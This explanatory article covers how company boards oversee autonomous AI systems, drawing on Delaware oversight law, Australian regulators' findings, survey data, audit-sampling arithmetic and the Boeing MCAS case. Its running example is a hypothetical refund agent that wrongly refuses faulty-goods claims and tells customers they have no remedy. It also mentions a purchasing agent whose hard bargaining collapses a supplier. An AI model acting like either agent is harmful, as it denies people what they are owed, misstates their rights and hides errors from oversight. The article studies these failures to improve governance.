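# Board oversight of decisions made by autonomous AI systems

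## How boards learn what automated systems do

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors to direct the company, and the directors are legally answerable for how it runs. Part of their job is to oversee the company by reading papers, dashboards and audit reports and attending presentations (together, board reporting), asking questions about them, and stepping in when something looks wrong. Companies leave more and more decisions to autonomous systems, which are software that makes and carries out decisions without a person approving each one, whether or not it uses machine learning. Such systems set prices, refuse insurance claims, drive cars and pay out money. Directors learn about these decisions almost entirely from what other people write about them, usually weeks later.

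### One refused refund

Suppose an online retailer puts an AI agent in charge of refunds. An AI agent is an autonomous system, built on a language model, that plans steps and acts through tools such as browsers, databases and payment systems. A customer writes 33 days after delivery to say that her $60 kettle arrived cracked, and attaches a photograph. The agent looks up the order and finds two passages in the company's refund policy. The first gives customers who change their mind 30 days to return goods, and the second gives a full refund on faulty goods for a year, as the consumer law of her country requires. The agent applies the 30-day rule, refuses the refund and tells her she has no other remedy. The refusal is wrong, and the statement about remedies misrepresents her legal rights.

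The system's log contains everything needed to find the mistake: her message, the photograph, the delivery date, both policy passages and the refusal. But no entry marks an error, because each lookup worked and the case closed normally.

The support team can't read a log of 40,000 decisions a week, so it works from a dashboard that shows the refusal rate, the average time per case and the share of cases closed without human help. The dashboard doesn't include the photograph or the two passages, so the team can't see from it why the agent refused the case. The team also checks 200 decisions a week by hand. If the agent makes this same mistake in 1% of cases, or 400 times a week, a random sample of 200 will contain two of them on average, and none in about 13% of weeks (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). Even when the sample includes one, the checker only confirms that the decision matches the passage the agent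 cited, which it does. Nobody is assigned to check whether the agent cited the right passage.

Once a month, the team sends the executive who runs customer operations a page of figures showing cost per case, speed and total refunds paid. The page leaves out the breakdown of refusals by type of complaint. Total refunds have fallen, partly because the agent wrongly refuses 400 claims a week. At $60 each, those refusals keep about $1.25 million a year in the company's account. The page doesn't separate that money from what the agent saved by catching fraudulent claims, so the error looks like good news to the executive.

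The board's audit committee, a few directors who meet quarterly, sees the agent as one line in a list of risks. Internal auditors have confirmed that the company has an AI policy, that the log exists and that only authorised staff can change the agent's instructions, but no auditor has tested whether the agent's decisions were right. The committee doesn't get the refusal rate because it counts as an operations figure.

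The full board then reads in its quarterly paper that the refund programme handled 520,000 cases at lower cost, with no significant control issues. About 5,200 of those cases repeat the kettle mistake, but a director could not learn this from the paper's summary, however carefully they read it. Each person in the reporting chain gave the next an accurate summary of what that person had asked for. A director might have asked how many refusals customers had successfully disputed, but that number might still have been small because the agent told customers they had no remedy.

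### What directors hand to others

Company law mostly supports the board's distance from the refunds. Many large American companies have their legal home in Delaware, where Section 141(a) of the *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business under management "by or under the direction of" its board. Big companies are managed mostly under the board's direction rather than by the board itself. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its corporate law, directors, who must be natural persons, set and oversee long-term plans and strategy and hire and fire the top executives. They also approve major transactions, some of which need the shareholders' consent too.

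Boards delegate the rest, which the statute provides for. Under section 141(c), a board can give a committee of directors nearly all of its powers, and a committee can pass them on to a subcommittee. A few acts stay with the full board, such as changing the bylaws where it has that power. Under section 142, the company also has officers, whose titles and duties come from the bylaws or a board resolution. The officers run the company and hire the people who run its parts.

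When clerks handled refunds, no board approved each one, and clerks made mistakes too. So the retailer's directors did nothing unusual in leaving refunds to managers, or in letting managers leave them to software. But errors spread differently with software. A clerk who misreads the policy gets only their own refunds wrong, and colleagues who read it correctly may notice. The agent repeats the same misreading 400 times a week, and no colleagues work alongside it who might catch the mistake.

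Directors can delegate work, but they still have a duty to see that the company has some way of finding out whether that work is lawful. The State of Delaware describes this duty as making good-faith efforts to ensure that the company has policies for complying with the laws that govern its operations, and to monitor whether senior management follows them.

### The accountability gap and its neighbours

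If a regulator takes an interest in the kettle, the retailer's directors will have to answer for it, even though they knew nothing about it during the months when they could have acted. This is an accountability gap, in which the people who must answer for a decision lacked the information they needed to do so. Such a gap can exist even when nobody hid anything and others in the company knew the facts or could have found them, as they could here, since the facts were in the log the whole time.

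Philosophers use a similar-sounding term, the responsibility gap, for a different problem. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the traditional view that the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does. He argued that learning machines break this link, because it is unfair to hold operators morally responsible or liable for behavior they cannot predict even in principle. In his view, society can either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can be blamed under the usual ideas of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* restates the argument as a matter of degree: the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible.

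Medsker and Virmani (2026) disagree, arguing in *The accountability vacuum* that a system's apparent decisions always result from goals, limits and permissions that people chose. "Always" may be too strong, but they seem to be right about the kettle. Someone at the retailer loaded two overlapping policy passages without specifying which one governs faulty goods, and someone else let the agent refuse claims without review. These people can be blamed, so Matthias's gap is absent, but there is still a large accountability gap. Conversely, a board that promptly receives a complete account of a failure nobody could have foreseen has no accountability gap, but it may still face the problem that worried Matthias.

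An attribution gap is a legal problem in which nobody can tie an act to a legal person. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call this the "legal attribution gap". They argue that today's technical protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and had permission to reach certain systems, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or under what legal authority it acted. They also argue that the gap affects rights as well as liabilities, since an agent's work can produce data or intellectual property that someone ought to own, and that it is worst where agents from different organisations deal with each other.

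The kettle case has no such gap, because the retailer's own agent refused the customer. The nearest real case, which Blycha and colleagues cite, is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The kettle case would be less clear if the customer had sent her own AI agent to negotiate, that agent had accepted a $10 voucher and waived her claim, and nobody could show afterwards who had authorized it to do so.

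Medsker and Virmani's term "accountability vacuum" describes a broader problem, that AI systems can act with serious consequences faster than society can attribute responsibility or repair the harm. They attribute it to chains of causes that no single actor controls, actions too fast for people to interrupt, and legal norms written for sequential human decisions. The term is a fair description of the whole problem, but for the study of boards it combines problems that need different solutions. Better reporting would close the retailer's accountability gap, but it would not settle who is to blame for an unforeseeable failure or whose agent struck a bargain. The customer would also still be out $60 until somebody acted on the report.

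### Care, loyalty and reliance on reports

Directors do not breach their duties merely by not knowing what an automated system does. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, a law-school text, distinguishes the standard of conduct, which describes what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, the test a court applies afterwards, which determines what a plaintiff must plead and prove. In Delaware the two standards differ so much that a director can fall well short of good practice without being held liable.

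Directors owe the company and its stockholders a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to be adequately informed when they make decisions. They need to read only what is material to the decision, but the State of Delaware expects them to read it critically. Courts typically intervene only for gross negligence, which the state defines as a drastic departure from what one would expect of a careful fiduciary. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company's benefit. It forbids them to engage in self-dealing or to have the company break the law to make a profit.

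The business judgment rule is a presumption in the directors' favour. If most of the board had no conflicting interest in a decision, and the directors made it with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess it, even if it turned out badly. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026), for example, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for company disputes, found after a trial that the directors of a supermarket company had acted in good faith when they suspended and later dismissed its chief executive, and it entered judgment for them. The rule protects only decisions, so courts need a separate test for cases where the board never heard about a problem and therefore made no decision on it.

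Section 141(e) fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions, reports or statements from its officers, its employees or a board committee. The protection extends to outside advisers if the company chose the adviser with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes that the matter is within the adviser's expertise. Without such a rule, delegation would hardly work, because each director would have to redo the work of everyone below. Because the reliance must be in good faith, a director who knows that a report is false is not protected. The section does not specify what a report must contain.

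Then there is exculpation, which means excusing someone from paying damages. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* allows a company to write into its certificate of incorporation that directors and officers will owe it and its stockholders no money for a breach of duty. The exceptions matter more than the rule. No such clause can cover:

- a breach of the duty of loyalty;
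- acts or omissions not in good faith, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law;
- a transaction that brought the person an improper personal benefit;
- directors' separate liability under section 174, which concerns unlawful dividends and share repurchases;
- an officer, in any action brought by the company or on its behalf.

Apart from those exceptions, the clause removes liability for carelessness, including gross negligence. Directors have been eligible for this protection since 1986, but certain senior officers only since 1 August 2022, according to Mintz's *Elimination of the Duty of Care In Delaware?* (2022), a law firm's note on the change. Because of the last exception, a company can still recover money from its head of operations for a careless act when it can recover none from its directors for the same act.

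A derivative suit is a lawsuit that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. A securities class action is a suit by investors who say that false or misleading statements cost them money.

In a derivative suit, the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. Shareholders must therefore first ask the board to act, or show with specific facts why the directors could not judge that request impartially. Open Casebook's *Shareholder Litigation* explains that direct suits by shareholders do not have this requirement. One way to show that directors could not be impartial is to show that they face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. Courts therefore consider the directors' liability at the start, on the complaint alone, before the plaintiffs have any right to collect evidence from the other side. Shareholders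 can partly make up for this lack of evidence with a books-and-records demand, a request to inspect board materials under section 220 of the same statute, often made before suing.

### When failing to watch becomes disloyalty

Delaware law long required little of directors who were unaware of misconduct at their companies. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), a case about employees who broke antitrust law, the state's supreme court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not set up a "corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing.

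The change came with the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Shareholders of Caremark, a health-care company, had sued its directors after a four-year government investigation. The suit concerned employees' alleged violations of health-care law, including payments for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients. The parties settled, and Chancellor William Allen had to decide whether the settlement was fair. He read *Graham* narrowly. He wrote that directors may assume employees are honest, but may not leave the company without information and reporting systems reasonably designed to bring timely and accurate information to management and the board. He left the level of detail in such systems to the board's business judgment. Because the case settled, Allen never had to apply his standard to directors after a trial.

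Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) adopted the standard and put it in the form that courts still use. Directors are liable for failed oversight, in what lawyers call a Caremark claim, only in one of two situations:

1. they utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls; or
2. they had such a system and consciously failed to monitor it, so that they disabled themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention.

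Directors can be liable if they never set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then ignored it. In both situations the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), a law firm's briefing for boards, joins the two situations with "and", which is presumably a slip, since a board can't ignore a system that it never set up.

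The facts of *Stone* closely resemble those of the kettle example, but the company was a bank, AmSouth, with about 600 branches and more than 11,600 employees. Two men running a Ponzi scheme persuaded staff at a Tennessee branch to open custodial accounts for their victims. At least one employee suspected something illegal in 2000, but the bank failed to file the required suspicious-activity reports on time. In 2004 AmSouth and its banking subsidiary paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The US Treasury's financial-crimes unit concluded that the bank's anti-money-laundering programme lacked adequate board and management oversight and that reporting to management was "materially deficient". AmSouth neither admitted nor denied this.

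The trial court described the case as one in which information was not reaching AmSouth's board because internal controls did not work. Despite this accountability gap, the directors were not held liable. A consultant's report showed that they had approved written policies, that a compliance officer had briefed them every year for five years, and that their audit committee had reviewed the programme each quarter. The plaintiffs conceded that the board had seen no red flag, meaning a warning so clear that ignoring it implies that a director knowingly disregarded a duty. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal and accused the plaintiffs of equating "a bad outcome with bad faith".

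The law requires bad faith for what ordinary people would call negligence, partly because of exculpation clauses. If a company has such a clause, its directors owe no damages for carelessness, so a claim for damages has to rest on loyalty. *Stone* held that good faith is part of the duty of loyalty, not a separate duty. A director who knowingly fails to perform a known duty is therefore disloyal, even if she has no money at stake.

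The other part is policy. Allen had written that directors cannot be expected to know every aspect of a business in detail, and that most corporate decisions never come to their attention. He also thought a test of liability that is hard to meet was probably good for shareholders, because capable people are more willing to serve on boards when misconduct at one branch cannot ruin them. The argument has some force, but the result is that courts give a board credit for having a reporting system and mostly don't ask whether it works. The Treasury unit and the court reached conclusions about the same bank that sound opposed but are consistent, because the unit was judging the programme and the court was judging the directors' state of mind.

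The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what falls below even this standard. In 2015, listeria in products from Blue Bell Creameries, which makes almost nothing but ice cream, killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff. According to the complaint, which drew on the company's minutes, inspectors had found dirty conditions in its plants since 2009, and management had received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The minutes for those years contain no discussion of them. Directors did hear of "a good report" from a Texas environmental regulator, and in September 2014 a manager told them that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

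The lower court had dismissed the claim as a complaint about how well Blue Bell's monitoring worked. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that effectiveness was not the issue, but it reversed because it found no monitoring by the board to assess. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time at meetings to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to pass safety reports to it. The directors answered that the company had sanitation manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The court concluded that the manuals and inspections showed only that *management* was nominally following the rules. It also found the briefings insufficient, reasoning that managers discuss operations at every company's board meetings and that the duty would be meaningless if this satisfied it.

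The court called food safety at Blue Bell "mission critical", a term still used for a risk so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it. Directors have to try to monitor such a risk, but they have wide freedom in how they do so.

*Marchand* was a ruling on the pleadings. The court took the shareholder's allegations as true, drew every fair inference in his favour and decided that he could collect evidence. It did not find that any Blue Bell director had acted in bad faith. The same caution applies to the later rulings on Boeing's board. Similar claims over AI remain largely untested.

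## What boards are told about AI today

Companies keep their board papers confidential, so outsiders rarely see what directors read about AI. Lawsuits make some papers public, but usually years later and only where something has gone badly wrong. For ordinary companies, the best evidence comes from financial regulators, who can require a company to answer their questions. Surveys cover many more companies, but they record respondents' opinions of their own oversight, and most come from organisations with something to sell.

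### What two Australian regulators found

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates how financial companies treat their customers, reviewed 23 companies in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice for *Beware the gap* (2024). The companies reported 624 uses of AI that affected consumers and were either running or in development in December 2023. The better companies regularly reported on AI risk as a whole to the board or one of its committees, while the poorer ones gave directors occasional reports on some of the risks, or none. ASIC doesn't say how many companies were in each group, and it didn't test whether the systems' outputs were right.

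Some companies needed extra time to list their AI systems. ASIC suspected that they had no inventory or had spread it across several registers. One company's policy required staff to enter every model in a register, but the company found that some were missing while preparing its answer to ASIC. A board paper based on that register would have understated how much AI the company used.

Another company used a model to score how likely borrowers were to default, and a bad score could lead it to refuse credit or lend less. About ten months after the model went live, a senior committee received an internal report that the model's developers had "limited understanding" of the outside platform they had used to build it. Nobody could explain how the variables affected an applicant's score. Despite the report, the company kept using the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler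 one. ASIC doesn't say whether the board ever saw the report.

In many cases, companies checked their models' outputs against business targets but not for harm to customers, the same problem as with the retailer's refund dashboard. However, most of the AI that ASIC reviewed helped people make decisions rather than deciding for them, so the review is better evidence about reporting on AI in general than about reporting on autonomous systems.

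In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined a group of the large banks, insurers and pension funds whose financial soundness it supervises. In a letter to the industry, APRA (2026) reported that boards took a strong interest in AI's benefits, but that many still lacked the technical knowledge to challenge managers on its risks. It also found that boards relied too much on summaries and vendors' presentations, and didn't examine closely enough how unpredictably a model might behave or how its failure would affect critical operations. The letter doesn't give the number of companies examined, and uses words like "many" and "few" instead of counts.

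APRA found weaknesses below the board too. Companies checked their AI by sampling at a single point in time, which APRA considers ill suited to models that change and degrade. Few monitored their models continuously. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, especially agents and automated decisions, so they may have been unable to give directors reliable assurance.

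APRA now expects boards to oversee monitoring with clearly defined triggers for action when a system goes wrong. ASIC has also written to the industry again and, according to the law firm Corrs, directed companies to put the letter before their boards and risk committees.

### What directors and executives report

Survey results differ widely on how many boards oversee AI. In *The New Realities of AI Governance*, a survey IBM published in October 2026, 98% of executives said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But in a July survey of American banks by the trade publisher Bank Director (2026), 21% said the board did not oversee AI risks at all. Governance Intelligence's *Boards grapple with AI as governance team struggle to define oversight* (2025) cites a McKinsey survey in which only 17% of organisations reported board-level involvement in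 AI governance.

Part of the spread comes from who was surveyed. IBM's polling firm questioned 3,221 senior executives in eight countries of Europe and the Middle East, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, which probably have more formal committees than a small American bank. The questions also differ. A company that adds "AI" to its risk committee's duties has assigned responsibility at board level, even if the committee never receives a report on it. Executives in the IBM survey disagreed about who is accountable for harm done by AI agents. Only 17% named the chief information or technology officer, the most common answer.

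Surveys of how often boards discuss AI ask different questions and get different results. About a quarter of directors discuss it at every board meeting, according to Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*. TechIntelPro puts that survey's sample at 772 directors and senior executives worldwide. IESE Business School got 15% from 130 directors and chief executives in 24 countries, as reported in The Corner's *AI being integrated slowly into board agendas, according to IESE study*. The *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, had about 200 respondents. More than 62% of directors in it said their boards set aside time for the full board to discuss AI, which could mean as little as one session a year.

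None of these questions covers what directors were given to read. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026), which had 192 respondents, nearly all of them independent directors, comes closer. It describes gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need, but it concerns risk in general, not AI specifically. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), about 600 directors of American public companies chose up to three skills that their board needed to strengthen "to provide more effective oversight", and 71% chose AI. They are probably right, but a board's level of AI expertise does not show whether the papers it receives are good.

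The organizations behind these results gain if boards feel they are falling behind. IBM sells AI and consulting, Protiviti and PwC sell advice on risk, NACD sells training to directors, and a law firm sponsored the Bank Director survey. This doesn't make the numbers false, but it's a reason to look closely at the headline ones.

In an IBM survey, 80% of executives said an AI-related incident had reached their "board or C-suite" in the past year. The C-suite is the group of top executives, so an incident that reached the chief technology officer but not the board would count. The figure also doesn't show how many incidents reached neither. In a separate June survey of 2,000 technology executives, IBM (2026) found an average of 54 AI agent incidents per organisation in a year, meaning unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. If every company had 54 incidents and each had a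 3% chance of reaching the board or C-suite, about 81% of companies would have at least one reach that level (1 − 0.97^54 ≈ 0.81), even though 97% of incidents would not. The two surveys covered different people and defined incidents differently, so this calculation is only an illustration.

IBM also reports that only 40% of the organisations where an incident reached senior leaders changed their AI policy in response. Market Business News objects in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* that the others may have fixed the software or retrained staff, which seems fair. It is more worrying that only 37% of respondents had a board-reviewed estimate of what gaps in their AI governance could cost.

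### Is the gap growing?

ASIC warned in 2024 that AI use would probably get ahead of the arrangements for governing it, because those arrangements are slow to change. Its own data gave this forecast only modest support. Governance lagged behind AI use at two of the 23 companies, was ahead of it at four and roughly matched it at the other 17, nine of which used little AI. Of the 14 companies that planned to use more AI, 13 were strengthening their governance or planned to, but only one seemed to have done so before expanding its use.

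More recent claims rest mostly on opinion. In IBM's June survey, 77% of organisations reported that AI adoption was already outpacing governance, but a figure from one point in time can't show a trend. In the October survey, 75% expected agents to have some decision-making autonomy by 2027, while 37% said their governance was designed to scale with agents. The first figure is a forecast and the second describes current governance, so the difference between them doesn't measure how far governance lags behind autonomy.

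To show that the gap is growing, researchers would have to ask similar companies the same questions in two different years, about both deployment and oversight. A few results come partway:

- NACD found that 65% of 132 directors put AI among their top five business issues in June 2026, against 27% in early 2025, according to Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* (2026). The two surveys may not have used the same words, and they measure attention, which can rise without any change in what the board receives.
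- PwC gives results from 2025 and 2026 for one question about directors' reasons for wanting a colleague replaced. The share citing insufficient expertise rose from 21% to 39%. But PwC put the question only to directors who wanted somebody replaced, and it covers expertise of every kind.
- The advisory firm ISS Corporate counted 84% more AI-related board disclosures by large American companies in 2024 than in 2023, according to Governance Intelligence. These are public statements about oversight, and a company can add one without changing its board papers.

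The evidence on deployment isn't much better. ASIC found that 57% of the uses of AI it reviewed were less than two years old or still in development, but it left out systems that companies had already retired, which exaggerates the growth. The technology executives in IBM's June survey expected to have 38% more agents by 2027, but they may not deploy that many.

AI use has almost certainly grown, and so has boards' interest in it. These data don't show whether the gap between use and oversight has widened. There is a decent argument that it has at companies where software now makes decisions it used to only advise on, because the number of unreviewed decisions can grow a thousandfold without adding a line to the quarterly board paper.

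### What a board paper on AI can miss

Judging by what regulators and survey firms ask about, a typical board paper on AI would have five parts: an inventory, adoption figures, savings, incidents and the status of the company's AI policy. The retailer from the refund example might fill them in like this:

| Part | What directors might read | What they would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 40 AI systems, six of them high-risk | Whether staff run others that nobody registered |
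| Adoption | The refund agent closes 85% of cases without staff | Whether it closes them correctly |
| Savings | Refund costs are down $2 million a year | How much of that the company owed to customers |
| Incidents | Two, both resolved | How many mistakes nobody recognised as incidents |
| Policy | Approved in March, 97% of staff trained | Whether the software follows the policy |

The incident line is the easiest to misread because it includes outages but omits wrong refusals, such as the kettle refusal. Counting appeals doesn't solve this, as the insurance cases below show. Sharma's *From systems of record to systems of trust* describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that bargains so hard for small savings that an essential supplier collapses. Every figure in the board paper would have looked excellent until the collapse.

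A careful director would therefore ask for evidence that the decisions themselves are right, and the answer will usually be a sample. Suppose that auditors draw 300 decisions at random from a million, judge each one correctly and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^300:

| True error rate | Wrong decisions in a million | Chance that 300 contain none |
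|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 1% | 10,000 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 97% |

A sample of 300 decisions with no errors is good evidence against an error rate of 5%, but the true rate may still be about 1%, or 10,000 wrong decisions in a million. After *n* checks with no errors, the highest error rate compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level is about 3/*n*, found by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p*. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free checks, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

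An error rate also counts every mistake equally. Suppose that 100 of the retailer's million decisions concern products that have injured somebody, where a wrong refusal could hide a safety defect. A sample of 300 decisions has about a 97% chance of containing none of these cases. Even if the auditors drew a new sample of 300 every quarter, each from a million new decisions with the same share of injury cases, they would have about an 89% chance of seeing none all year (0.9999^1,200 ≈ 0.89).

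Auditors can remedy this by checking all 100 cases, which takes little work, but only if someone thought of the category beforehand and the log labels the cases correctly. If the log records the agent's own classification, auditors who search it for faulty goods will miss the cases that the agent misclassified, such as the kettle.

A sample also goes out of date when the system changes. ASIC describes a company whose outside vendor recalibrated its credit-scoring model. The company noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing", and it kept no record of the change's effects. Any sample taken before the change would have described scores the company no longer used. Another company noticed unexpected scores in its weekly monitoring, traced the cause and found that no customers had suffered. It could have given its board a much better answer from this ordinary monitoring.

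### Agents that no inventory lists

Auditors can only sample decisions from systems they know about. If nobody registered an agent, its decisions won't appear in the sample, however large it is.

APRA found staff using AI tools outside approved controls. In many cases companies had no technical barrier to prevent this and relied on written policy or on detecting the use afterwards. In IBM's June survey, 70% of technology executives said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track, though this covers technology of all kinds. Neither source gives the number of unapproved agents, which would be hard to get by surveying executives because they can't count agents they don't know about.

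Employees don't need to break any rules for this to happen. Patel (2026), in *What does agentic AI mean for boards?*, describes someone who uses an approved tool to build an agent for their own work. Colleagues start using the agent too, and soon it runs at a scale nobody tested or approved, with no record of its actions. The inventory would correctly list the tool, but a director reading it would not learn that staff had built a hundred agents with that tool. Patel writes for Board Intelligence, which sells software for board papers. The company's product chief says one can "almost guarantee" that staff are building agents. He has a commercial reason to say so, but APRA's findings point the same way.

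Sharma wants boards to demand an audit of these hidden agents, which he considers a bigger risk than AI bought from vendors. The audit is a good idea, but it is doubtful that hidden agents are the bigger risk. APRA found that AI is increasingly built into ordinary business software, where the buyer can't see which model it depends on or what data trained it. In IBM's October survey, 54% of executives admitted gaps in their governance of AI used by suppliers and partners, and only 21% continuously monitored third-party AI risk. An update can also turn a purchased product, such as accounting software, into an autonomous system, and the company's inventory may not record the change.

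To find either kind, a company has to search records other than the inventory, such as logs of which accounts read customer files or make payments. APRA found that companies had not yet adapted their access controls to nonhuman users such as AI agents, which makes this search harder. An agent that runs under an employee's login may look just like the employee in the logs.

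## Boeing and the flight software missing from board reports

A company can also know about an autonomous system and still leave it out of board reports. Boeing's engineers designed and tested the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the tail of a 737 MAX without a command from the pilots. Wrong sensor readings activated it on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

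Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the case go forward. In August 2026 the same judge dismissed a second suit, over a panel that blew off a Boeing jet in flight. Boeing had rebuilt its board reporting in the meantime, so the two cases come close to a before-and-after comparison, although the second accident involved no autonomous system.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger, more efficient engines higher and further forward than on earlier models. When the plane flew with its nose high, the engine housings produced lift and tended to push the nose higher still. This mattered only in unusual manoeuvres, but certification rules require the controls to get steadily heavier as a pilot pulls the nose up, and the MAX's didn't. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle like the previous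 737, so that airlines could switch pilots to it without costly simulator training.

Boeing solved the problem with software, which worked like this:

1. A vane on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning that it loses lift.
2. If the reading passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
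3. The stabiliser kept moving for up to about ten seconds, and by as much as 2.5 degrees.
4. Pilots could interrupt this with switches on their control columns. Five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again if the reading was still high.

The plane had two vanes, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. This was less dangerous in Boeing's first design, because MCAS also had to detect strong g-forces before it acted and could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition there and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. After that, one wrong vane reading could trigger MCAS. The stabiliser's full nose-down travel was a little under 5 degrees, so two activations that the pilots didn't counter could move it almost to its limit.

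On the Lion Air flight, the vane read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots brought the nose up and MCAS pushed it down again more than 20 times before the pilots lost control. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but they were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

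Manufacturers must rank each failure by severity, and the ranking determines how much analysis and backup a system needs. Boeing ranked an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". It reasoned that the fault would look like a runaway stabiliser motor, and that pilots, who train for that, would respond within seconds. Boeing tested this with pilots in a simulator by making the tail move on its own, but it didn't simulate the broken sensor that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the bad sensor reading also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' instruments disagree, so the crews faced several apparent emergencies at once.

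Because of that ranking, Boeing didn't treat MCAS as safety-critical and could let it depend on a single sensor. It also got permission from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, although a jury acquitted the one prosecutors charged.

### What directors read before and after the first crash

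Most of what outsiders know about the board's papers comes from the shareholders' complaint. Boeing had given the shareholders more than 44,100 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages, in response to a books-and-records demand. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) takes its facts from that complaint, so the account below is what the shareholders alleged.

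No director asked about the MAX's safety while Boeing was developing it, according to *Boeing*, a law firm's note on the ruling (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues). The board mainly wanted to know how quickly and cheaply the company could produce a rival to Airbus's new model. It let the chief executive settle the final specifications and build the plane without coming back for approval.

Managers sent the directors monthly business summaries. When managers did raise safety with the board, they wrote mostly about how a safety problem would affect the business. The board had no committee for airplane safety, though many other aviation companies had one. Its audit committee was responsible for risk in general but concentrated on financial risks and didn't take on airplane safety. The committee's yearly update to the full board on compliance risks left airplane safety out.

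Boeing's internal Safety Review Board was a group of managers with no connection to the board of directors. The court wrote that the company's main process for reporting safety problems "had no link to the Board and no Board reporting mechanism". The directors never heard that engineers had worried about MCAS's dependence on one sensor, or that workers at the 737 MAX factory had complained of exhaustion and schedule pressure.

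This differs from the retailer's refunds, where each layer passed a less detailed summary to the next. If the complaint is right, Boeing's reporting line for safety ended below the board. To learn about MCAS, a director would have had to ask about it by name, but nobody had told the directors what it was called.

Even the first crash, of a Lion Air plane on 29 October 2018, did little to change this. The earliest message to the board in the court record is an email from the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, on 5 November. It didn't mention MCAS, the lack of a backup sensor, or the missing alert that should have warned pilots when sensors disagreed. Managers told directors that attending a board meeting about the crash was optional, and no minutes exist for the first meeting after the crash. Muilenburg blamed the crew and assured the board that the MAX was safe. The head of compliance still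 didn't list product safety among that year's compliance risks.

The directors' lawyers, Abrams and Shindel (2021), give a different account in *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*. They point out that the plane had crashed at sea and that Boeing depended on Indonesian investigators for information, much of which was only emerging on 5 November. Boeing sent airlines a description of MCAS five days later. Muilenburg then briefed the board repeatedly, including at a special meeting on 23 November, and told the directors that Boeing's engineers and the FAA judged the plane safe to fly. The second crash was on 10 March 2019. The directors learned on the evening of 12 March that MCAS might have played a role, and they met the next morning and recommended grounding the fleet.

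Both versions could be largely true. A board can hold meetings, listen to experts and still learn too little if every report comes from the people whose decisions are in question.

### The 2021 ruling

On 7 September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the oversight claim against the directors to proceed. She considered airplane safety mission-critical for Boeing, just as the Delaware Supreme Court had considered food safety mission-critical for Blue Bell.

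Zurn's main conclusion was that the complaint described a board with no system for monitoring safety. No committee was directly responsible for safety, board meetings had no regular time for it until after the second crash, and employees had no way to bring their concerns to directors. Managers gave the board occasional safety updates, but Zurn described them as "one-sided at best and false at worst", and she wrote that directors had passively accepted Muilenburg's assurances.

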